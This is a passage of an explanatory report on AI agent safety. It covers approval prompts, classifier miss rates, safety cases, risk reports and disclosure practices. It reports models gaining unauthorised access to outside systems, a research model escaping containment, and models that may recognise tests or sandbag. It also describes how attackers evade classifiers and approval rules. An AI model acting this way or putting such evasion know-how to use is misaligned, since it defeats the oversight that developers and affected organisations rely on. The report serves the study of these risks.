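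Microsoft also advises matching the level of approval to how reversible an action is and how much damage it could do. The assistant might save a draft freely, ask before it sends a reply, and require a second person's agreement before it deletes a mailbox. Designers should also monitor how often an agent asks for approval, since an unusual run of requests may be an attempt to exhaust the user.

Letting users set rules in advance is a less certain way to reduce prompts. A third group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action before the day began. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that came up. This group blocked less overreach than the people who decided on each action individually.

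An approver also needs to know what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had set actions to be approved automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. A prompt might show only the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code that file contains.

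Classifiers have the same difficulty. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean", a command that programmers use to delete files left over from building a program. What it deletes depends on a settings file in the project, so in one project it removes only those files, while in another it removes the source code and its entire history. A check that reads only the command cannot distinguish the two cases.

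Caper runs each command in an isolated container, records which files it changes and which connections it attempts, and gives this record to a model that approves or rejects the result. If the model rejects it, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. In 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, harmful outcomes occurred in 7.8% of cases with Caper and at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. One of the six was Anthropic's auto mode, but with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the comparison does not measure Anthropic's product. Caper also has to keep the container off the open network, because restoring the container cannot recover data that has already been sent.

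### Working out the residual risk

A miss rate does not by itself indicate how much harm to expect. That also depends on how often the agent overreaches. If an agent takes *N* actions, overreaches with probability *r* at each one, and faces a check that misses a share *m* of overreaches, then:

expected overreaches that get through = *N* × *r* × *m*

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is an overreach. This rate is illustrative, since none of these tests measured how often agents overreach in ordinary work. In 10,000 actions, the agent would overreach 10 times on average, and a check with a 17% miss rate would miss an average of 1.7 of these. The chance that it misses at least one is about 82%. The table shows how the result varies with the measured miss rate.

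| Source of the miss rate | Miss rate | Overreaches that get through, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, planted commands, August | 11% | 1.1 |
| Auto mode, real overreaches, March | 17% (interval 9% to 30%) | 1.7 (0.9 to 3.0) |
| People outside software, Yan's simulated day | 40% | 4.0 |
| Auto mode, vague requests, April | 81% | 8.1 |
| Paid testers, planted commands, August | 86% | 8.6 |

The calculation treats the two rates as independent, but vague requests probably raise both, since the agent guesses more often and the classifier has less to compare those guesses with. The calculation also applies only to accidents, not to repeated attacks.

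False alarms are also part of the residual problem. With a 0.4% rate of needless blocks, the classifier stops about 40 legitimate actions in the same 10,000, along with 8.3 real overreaches, so only about one block in six is justified. Reviewers who mostly find classifier mistakes among the blocked actions may develop approval fatigue again and start approving them without reading.

Whether 1.7 overreaches are acceptable depends on whether the team could recover from them. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Such review may work for a few carefully presented decisions, but Anthropic's testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands, even early in their sessions. A credential with narrow permissions is therefore the safer protection for a live database.

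## What an agent could do and what it would do

How often an agent overreaches is a measure of its propensity, which is what it tends to do. Its capability is what it can achieve if it tries. The email assistant can probably write a convincing fraudulent invoice, though it may never do so unless someone asks.

To measure capability, testers tell the model to try as hard as it can, give it good tools and many attempts, and record the best result. The best result matters because one success proves that the model has the skill, but many failures may only mean that the testers chose poor tools. To measure propensity, testers put the model in an ordinary-looking situation where it could do something harmful and count how often it does so without being told to.

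### How risk analysis uses each

Analyses of catastrophic risk usually start with capability. AI companies define thresholds, such as a level of hacking skill, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Propensity matters once a company has to argue that a model with a dangerous skill will not use it.

OpenAI slowed its model development in August 2026 because of evidence about both what its models could do and what they would do. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking, which concerns capability. It also cites a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident was evidence of the models' behavior as well as their capability.

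A worst-case analysis leaves out *p*(*a*), the term in the formula for expected loss that includes propensity. One reason is that an agent hijacked by prompt injection uses its skills for the attacker's purposes, so its behaviour when left alone is a poor guide to what it might do. Propensity can also change with a new model or a reworded prompt, while the agent's permissions stay the same.

Capability still matters in a worst-case analysis, because permission to run any program is more dangerous when the model can write better programs.

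### A short safety case

Companies can combine both kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the argument must stand up to challenge and covers only one context of use. *Safety Cases* (2024) illustrates the main types of argument with a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness). A fourth type, deference, relies on a credible AI adviser's judgement that a system is safe.

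A small safety case for an agent that maintains a company's software could have as its top claim that the agent will not permanently destroy the customer database during one year of this work.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot: the model lacks the skill to reach the live database from its test area | Specialists gave it good tools and hundreds of attempts, and it always failed | A more capable model, or signs that this one held back |
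| It would be stopped: the agent's credentials do not allow deletion, and staff can restore the data | Engineers tried to delete a volume with those credentials and failed, then restored a backup | A forgotten token with full access, or a safeguard that someone has switched off |
| It does not tend to: the model leaves live data alone when it has a chance to delete it | It made no attempt in 3,000 simulated jobs | Signs that it recognised the simulations, or a planted instruction |

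Any one of the three sub-claims would be enough to protect the database if it were certain. Suppose instead that each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The agent destroys the database only if all three are wrong, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000 if the sub-claims are independent. But a model skilled enough to reach the database is also more likely to find a gap in the safeguards and to recognise a simulation. If a better model raises each chance of error to 50%, the probability rises 125-fold, to 1 in 8.

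If the company later lets the agent read strangers' email, the company will need a new safety argument because the context has changed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) accepts that some doubt will remain even in a well-supported safety case, so whoever approves the agent has to decide how much doubt to tolerate.

### Why "it cannot" does not last

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on models' inability to cause harm, and that models would eventually become too capable for that argument. For hacking, this took less than two years. In November 2024, *Safety case template for frontier AI* set out how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills by identifying the ways it might cause harm, designing test tasks that stand in for them, and showing that the model does badly on those tasks. By August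 2026, OpenAI had its preliminary evidence about Astra, and a company with such evidence can hardly base its safety case on inability.

The argument that an agent attempting harm would be stopped also weakens as models become more capable. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which concerns AI systems that manipulate people, points out that control arguments assume the testers' own attacks are at least as good as any the model could devise. That assumption is difficult to defend once the model is about as capable as human experts.

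Even enforced limits depend partly on the model's skill. The $500 prepaid card, for example, fails if the model can find and use a flaw in the bank's software. In the July incident, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. The company concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. As models improve, more of the argument must therefore rest on what they tend to do.

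### Models that recognise a test

Evidence about tendencies has its own weakness. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real work, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *r* in real work, recognises a share *q* of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Then:

rate of misbehaviour in tests = *r* × (1 − *q*)

The 3,000 clean simulations in the safety case would normally give about 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the model recognised 90% of them as tests, only about 300 were informative, and the upper limit rises to 1 in 100. If it recognised all of them, they provide no information about real work. Testers have trouble estimating this share because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

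The most serious actions are the hardest to test realistically. No company will give a model a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, so testers have to invent one, and the model may find it implausible. Capability tests can also be unreliable, because a model could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and raised evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, as a weakness of the alignment tests.

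Models can also mistake real systems for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking evaluations. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. If Claude believed what it was told, these cases are weaker evidence of how it would treat a target it knew to be real, although the organisations were still affected.

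Developers can supplement tests by searching records of what their models have done. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a group of transcripts containing the fourth. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026 that covers the period up to 15 July. It considers three sources of catastrophe: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The section on misalignment comes closest to a safety case for agents.

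In a pilot report from August 2025, Anthropic considered several pathways to harm, including a model that quietly does poor work on safety research, one that plants hidden weaknesses in code or in the training data of later models, and one that copies itself out of the company's control. For each pathway, Anthropic assessed what the model could do, what it was inclined to do and how likely it was to be detected. It also treated use inside the company separately from use by customers, and reversible harm separately from irreversible harm.

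Anthropic divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims, which broadly follow the pattern of the small safety case above:

- **It cannot.** Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (claim 1).
- **It does not tend to.** Known misalignment, and hidden misalignment that appears only in some situations, should do little harm (claims 2 and 4). Severe hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour throughout is "very unlikely" (claim 3).
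- **It would be stopped.** Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 (claim 5), but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the kind in claim 3 (claim 6).

The remaining two claims are that the threat modelling is sufficient and that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

Because claim 6 is comparatively weak, the argument relies heavily on claim 3. Anthropic supports claim 3 with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Each of these alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they can justify "very unlikely" if they would go wrong for different reasons. For example, four independent pieces of evidence that each cut the odds to a third would together cut them to 1/81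 of their original value. If earlier models could also tell when they were being tested, however, the experience with those models and the current alignment tests share a flaw, so together they reduce the odds by less. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that capabilities and propensities change suddenly as models get larger.

Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was "low", up from "very low" in February. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considers another disclosure more serious. For eleven months, until April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with the models. An argument that a safeguard would stop a model fails if nobody has switched the safeguard on, however well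 it did in tests.

METR has reviewed two parts of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. This allowed them to judge the reasoning but not to check the evidence independently.

METR had extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but was less sure of the conclusion about their capabilities, finding it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

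The report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment, a small step towards deferring to AI judgments about safety. *Safety Cases* judged in 2024 that AI systems were far from credible enough for that. Today's models are much more capable, but a misaligned model's opinion of its own safety would be weak evidence.

### OpenAI's pause and its new reviews

On 20 September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment and asked an outside chatbot a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Hazard analysts had warned about this kind of failure, in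 which the stop command comes too late.

OpenAI paused the training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until 1 October. It decided to start a new training run with improvements to alignment rather than resume training the model involved. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI calls such a safety case an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

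OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the resulting procedures, which include safety cases and a review of the model and its safeguards before each wider stage of use. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
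| Internal use | In employees' real work, with access to the internet, Slack and OpenAI's source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | With outside users | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

At the research stage, the case rests on the claim that harmful actions would be stopped, because OpenAI does not think alignment alone can yet be relied on to prevent harm. When employees start using the model, the case shifts towards the claim that the model does not tend to take such actions. At the same time, the model gains access to much more that it could damage. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, had already announced a compulsory alignment evaluation for Astra at this point.

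A model might detect that it is being tested in that evaluation and behave differently, a problem called evaluation awareness. OpenAI partly addresses this by replaying its employees' real Codex sessions, which should look less artificial than invented scenarios. It also tests how easy a model is to monitor, for instance whether its written reasoning reveals any intention to cheat. Before a public release, OpenAI can examine how the model behaved in employees' real work, and outside organisations test the most capable models.

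OpenAI also built a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. As 日本時事新聞 explains, the control works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. It would have made a great difference in September, when the delay came after the alarm, but it does not affect the 15 minutes before the alarm.

### Putting numbers on catastrophe

Researchers disagree about whether risk estimates should use numbers instead of words such as "low" or "very unlikely". *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends numerical measures and clear thresholds, borrowing from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The argument for numbers is that words can hide disagreement. A rise from "very low" to "low" might mean that a risk has doubled or that it has grown a hundredfold, so readers cannot tell whether they would find the increase acceptable.

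Numbers work reasonably well for cyber misuse, in which people use AI to carry out attacks. A simple model is:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose 50 criminal groups each make 20 attacks a year on an industry, 2% succeed and each success costs $500,000. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI lets each group make twice as many attacks and raises the success rate to 3%, the loss triples to $30 million. Analysts can get the starting figures from police reports, insurance claims and companies' own records, and run experiments to estimate how much AI helps an attacker. The estimates are rough because many victims never report an attack and AI changes faster than the records do. But analysts can compare each year's forecast with what happened and correct the model.

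Loss of control has no comparable record, which is one reason Carlucci and colleagues rejected numerical models for it. Suppose analysts divide loss of control into four steps: a model acquires a harmful goal, acts on it, evades detection and does irreversible damage. If experts' estimates for each step range from 1% to 50%, the combined probability could be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 16.

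The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence about the early steps, but even a simple rate is hard to calculate. Anthropic's first search found 3 incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or 1 in 47,000. The wider search found 4 in 481 million, or about 1 in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because the wider search included a huge number of transcripts in which Claude had no internet access. Neither rate measures how often such an incident would grow into a catastrophe.

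Breaking the risk into steps can still show where experts disagree and which safeguard would matter most. For cyber misuse, a company can reasonably set a limit on expected loss and check whether it stays within it. For loss of control, it would do better to publish a range for each step and explain the reasons behind it, because nobody knows enough to give a single figure. A range as wide as 1 in 100 million to 1 in 16 cannot justify accepting an irreversible loss.

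## What users, researchers and regulators are told

Anthropic and OpenAI have published a lot about how their agents could fail, but most agent developers publish much less. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al.) records what was publicly available on 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. Twelve are chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Five operate a web browser or a whole device, and 13 are platforms on which businesses build agents for work such as sales and customer support.

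The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, from its price to how a user can stop it. They used public documents, websites and demonstrations, and did not test the agents. They then gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries.

Eight of the fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing, risk evaluation, safety evaluations, outside testing, benchmarks, rewards for reporting flaws, and known incidents. Across the 30 agents, the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%), compared with 92 of the other 1,110 entries (8%).

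The amount of safety information varied widely. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had it in just one. Business platforms had no information in 66% of their safety fields, browser agents in 60% and chat agents in 44%. These figures changed somewhat as the researchers revised their work. In February 2026, the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* gave 64% for browser agents and 63% for business platforms, reversing their order. The difference between the two means little because the index includes only five browser agents.

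### Cards for models and cards for agents

Developers usually report their safety tests in a system card, a document describing a system's abilities, tests and safeguards. Most cards cover a model rather than an agent. Staufer and colleagues found cards specific to only four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One of their case studies counts only two, but their main findings and summary both give four.) According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the 30 agents had the highest levels of autonomy, so at least nine of those had no published safety evaluation of their own.

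A model's card is a poor guide to an agent's risks, because much of the risk comes from the agent's tools, memory and permissions. PocketOS could not have learned about the token in its own files from a card for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent does cover some risks that depend on the whole product, which OpenAI could test because it controls both the model and the software around it. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model may not be able to examine the model closely, and the model's developer does not know which tools the company will add.

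### What the index can and cannot measure

A blank in the index means that the researchers found no public information. The developer may still have tested the agent thoroughly and kept the results private. For known incidents, a blank may mean that none have occurred. Only 23% of the companies replied to the researchers, who received substantive comments on just four of the 30 agents.

The choice of agents also affects the result. Staufer and colleagues left out agents that only write code, agents for a single field such as law, and agents that AI companies use only internally. They favoured products with many users or large companies behind them, and smaller developers may publish more or less. They read documents in English and Mandarin. Only one of the five Chinese developers had published a safety framework, but the researchers caution that the others may follow rules they have not published.

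Some developers have published much more since the cutoff of 31 December 2025. In 2026 Anthropic reported how often auto mode misses overreaching actions, and OpenAI described the reviews a model must pass before wider use. Microsoft extended its catalogue of agent failures after a year of attacking real systems. These companies already led the index on safety reporting, so their additions probably do little to fill the gaps in the index for other companies.

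### What users see

Users mostly receive controls and warnings instead of an analysis, and the controls differ a good deal between products. Staufer and colleagues found three command-line agents that ask before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands, and four browser agents that ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Five agents offer a mode in which the user watches critical actions as they happen. Ten record their actions and the model's reasoning in detail, and another six show only a summary of the reasoning.

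Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had none, although they act on their own: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms let customers stop all their agents at once but not individual ones. Users of the browser agents Comet and Browser Use could not easily step in once a task had begun.

A permission prompt also leaves out most of what a designer would want to know about the risk. It may show a command, but not how often people approve dangerous commands by mistake. Anthropic has published that figure for Claude Code, along with the miss rates of the classifier that now makes most of these decisions. A user who sees only the prompts has no particular reason to look for these figures.

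Some help pages are more candid. OpenAI warns about leaks in Lockdown Mode, and Anthropic advises users to set a deny rule when a limit must hold. These are more useful than a general warning that AI can make mistakes, because they identify a weakness and, in Anthropic's case, a remedy.

Businesses that build their own agents have to do part of the analysis themselves. HubSpot Breeze lets a company create an agent by filling in a template. Approval is on by default, but an agent that starts automatically, for instance when a customer's record changes, can work without it. HubSpot reports that a security firm tested the platform but does not publish the method or the results, so a company cannot tell whether the test covered anything like the agent it is building.

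People who deal with someone else's agent usually receive the least information. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent tells users or anyone else by default that they are dealing with an AI. Six agents identified themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, so that a website could verify where they came from. A gym or restaurant may therefore be unable to tell that an agent made a booking, let alone find out how that agent might fail.

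### What researchers can read

Researchers can draw on system cards, risk reports and engineering articles, whose contents overlap. A system card mainly gives test results from around the time of release. In a risk report, a company argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineering articles are often the best source on a single safeguard, since they may explain how it works, what it misses and which alternatives the engineers rejected.

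For most agents, however, developers publish little about safety. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information on outside testing for 23. The developers of half the agents referred to a general safety framework. All but five agents had certificates of compliance with security standards, but these standards mainly concern how a company manages and protects its data and systems, so a certificate is weak evidence about how often an agent exceeds its instructions.

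In the University of Cambridge's announcement, Staufer calls the contrast between what developers publish on capabilities and on safety "a weaker form of safety washing". The phrase fits developers that publish impressive benchmark scores and no safety results. But developers had published capability benchmarks for only nine of the 30 agents, and internal safety results for five. Many publish few measurements of any kind, although they describe their products' features at length.

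A developer can also publish safety research without publishing a safety evaluation of its product. Perplexity has published work on defending against prompt injection, but the index found no safety evaluation of its browser agent, Comet. In 2025, outside researchers found several prompt injection flaws in Comet, including one that let an attacker extract data from services the user had connected.

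### What regulators receive

Regulators can demand documents that the public never sees. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to companies that train the largest AI models and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In the European Union, developers can choose to follow the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable models.

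| Document | Who receives it | What the developer may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: safety framework | The public | Trade secrets, and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| SB 53: transparency report on a new model | The public | The same |
| SB 53: summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | The law exempts them from public records requests |
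| SB 53: reports of critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | The law exempts them from public records requests |
| EU code: full framework and model report | The EU's AI Office | Very little, since the AI Office is meant to have unredacted access |
| EU code: summaries of the framework and model report | The public, where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken the safeguards |

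A company that redacts a document published under SB 53 must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years. The description lets a reader tell a redacted passage from a subject the company never considered, but the reader still can't judge whether the missing evidence supports the conclusion.

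Neither set of rules covers most of the failures discussed so far. Both apply to developers of large models, so they usually don't cover a company that builds an agent on another company's model. SB 53 also concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The PocketOS deletion was a disaster for a small company and its customers, but it fell far below that threshold.

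### Reading the frameworks as a design

Carlucci and colleagues analysed a coding agent and, in the same study, examined what companies' published frameworks leave out. They used systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA), a method for finding gaps in a system's design before anyone builds it. Engineers usually apply it to a concept of operations, a document that sets out who controls what, which commands they can give and what feedback they receive.

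AI companies do not publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for a generic developer. They drew on the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as system cards, risk reports and laws. They recorded a gap wherever the sources did not specify something. They then compared the requirements they derived with other evidence, such as operational research and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each requirement as supported, violated or unknown.

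The first step identified about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The sources described day-to-day safeguards in detail, including access controls, sandboxes, monitoring and code review. The questions about these safeguards were mostly about whether they were sufficient, for example whether reviewers could keep up with the volume of code. The larger omissions were about who is in charge.

For four tasks, the sources did not identify anyone responsible:

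- keeping the rules on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk and preparing the quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model
- reporting incidents

The sources also don't identify who writes the policies that the technical safeguards enforce. These safeguards are a sandbox, a list of permitted commands, access controls and automated tests for security-relevant changes. A sandbox can work correctly while someone keeps adding exceptions to its settings. Code reviewers look at individual changes, so they may not notice how far the whole set of rules has loosened. This is the correlated drift that the same researchers found with FRAM.

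The third pattern concerns who decides how widely a company uses a model. The sources identify someone who can temporarily expand its use before an audit is complete, but nobody with matching authority to reduce it. If the same is true inside a company, staff who discover that a new model is too capable for its safeguards must first find someone entitled to restrict it. Delays of this sort caused several of the late stop commands in the hazard analyses.

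A real company may have assigned people to every task without publishing the details, and Carlucci and colleagues do not claim otherwise. But outsiders cannot check an unpublished arrangement. The omission is most problematic for the risk assessments and quarterly summaries, which correspond to legal duties. Carlucci and colleagues expect outsiders to be able to verify such duties, but under SB 53 the summaries go to a state office, so the public still could not read them.

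Even a complete framework would describe only how the company intends its safeguards to work. To detect drift, an auditor would need figures collected over time, such as the delay between an alert and a response and the other measures from the FRAM analysis. Current regulation does not generally require companies to disclose these figures. Carlucci and colleagues propose giving an auditor the full figures in confidence and publishing only totals or redacted versions.

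### Evidence that METR could not publish

Outside reviewers can sometimes examine information that is not public. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It cited security and commercial reasons for not publishing everything itself, and said that evaluators would share evidence and conclusions about the risks.

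METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how extensive such access can be and how little of the evidence readers may see. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which affects how quickly models could outgrow their safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR devoted the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work between 12 August and 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

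METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material was confidential and could help competitors move faster.

Readers can still examine part of the argument, because METR published alternative analyses that show how much its result depends on the method. Using Anthropic's version of an index of AI capabilities, METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

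Other conclusions are much harder to check. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and called this judgement substantially uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. Readers therefore learn that METR found no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration, but not how it reached that conclusion.

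Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the published part. That may be right, but METR also cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, and readers can't check because some of it is redacted.

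METR secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions difficult to describe without revealing the redacted information. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, was less explicit about redactions. Participants could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

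A document without redactions may still leave out important evidence by summarising it, which can be harder for readers to notice than a blacked-out passage. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, Anthropic did not ask it to comment on any specific redactions. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised. METR did not assess whether leaving out the underlying material was appropriate.

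Legislators, like other readers, have so far not obtained the unredacted assessment. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for it on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

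## Reasons for keeping the analysis private, and the replies

The two main reasons developers publicly give for withholding their analysis are that it could help attackers and that it could help competitors. When Anthropic announced wider access for outside evaluators in October 2026, it wrote that some of its safety information "could be useful to malicious actors, or is commercially sensitive". Outsiders may suspect other reasons, such as that the developer fears lawsuits, that it doubts users would read the analysis, or that no analysis was done. These are inferences, because a developer that publishes nothing does not have to explain why.

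### Helping attackers

The security argument runs as follows:

1. An attacker who knows how an agent works can plan a better attack.
2. A published analysis describes how the agent works and where it is weak.
3. Publishing the analysis therefore makes attacks more likely to succeed.

Microsoft's year of testing supports the claim that such knowledge helps attackers. Many of its most damaging attacks relied on capability disclosure, in which an agent reveals details such as its tools or its approval rule. When a chatbot reveals its instructions, the damage is mostly to the company's reputation, but when an agent does, an attacker can design an attack around the actual system. For example, if the email assistant asks for approval only when a message has an attachment, an attacker who learns this can get it to paste the confidential text into the message itself.

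But Microsoft's testers often got these details just by asking the agent. Leaving them out of the documentation may therefore hide them mainly from honest users, who don't think to ask.

The classic reply to the security argument comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military communication system must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers can keep a key or password secret but should assume that their opponent knows the rest of the design. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, because attackers first have to work out how it is built. They object to secrecy as the main protection, because someone can still find a hidden flaw and the designers may feel safer than they are.

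Secrecy can also put defenders at a disadvantage. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, discuss a weakness in the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. They warn that attackers can learn of such a problem long before most defenders do, and think secrecy probably delayed the development of cryptographic protection for the system.

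Enforced limits can meet Kerckhoffs's standard. If the harness blocks mail to addresses outside the company, an attacker who reads about the rule still cannot get the assistant to break it. The attacker may look for another way to send information out, but people who want to help the developer close such gaps can look for them too.

### Checks that attackers can practise against

Kerckhoffs's principle is harder to apply to a statistical check, which always lets some bad actions through. If a developer reports that a classifier misses 17% of overreaching actions, attackers still don't know which ones. But if the developer publishes the classifier itself, attackers can find out by trying any number of wordings on their own computers.

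Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets past the classifier. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can run 10,000 tests without anyone noticing. If the attacker has to use the live product, and the developer closes an account after 20 blocked attempts, the same search takes about 500 accounts.

In 2025 OpenAI released some safety classifiers with their weights, the internal settings that determine how a model behaves. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, told Fortune (2025) that this could help attackers as well as defenders, and would make similar safeguards easier to get around.

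Secrecy offers less protection against attackers who can use the product. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) uses a second language model as the attacker, which revises its prompt after each reply and needs no access to the target's internals. According to the paper, defences that did well on fixed tests have failed once attackers could adapt. An unpublished classifier is therefore useful mainly when the developer can detect and stop repeated attempts.

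Publishing the tests could also make them less useful. Hall and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once people aim for it. A developer could train a model to pass a published test without making the model safer in general. They know of no good parallel in computer security, where publishing a system's details does not in itself make the system less useful. But they point out that outsiders cannot fully understand an AI system without knowing what its developers measured. A reasonable compromise is to publish what a test measures, how many cases it includes and the results, while keeping some cases secret and periodically replacing them.

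Anthropic published its threat model and miss rates for auto mode, along with a command that prints the classifier's full default rules. Attacks by outside researchers have since helped Anthropic strengthen the classifier. Anthropic had a lot to lose and still considered the risk of publishing acceptable, though this does not prove that publication did no harm.

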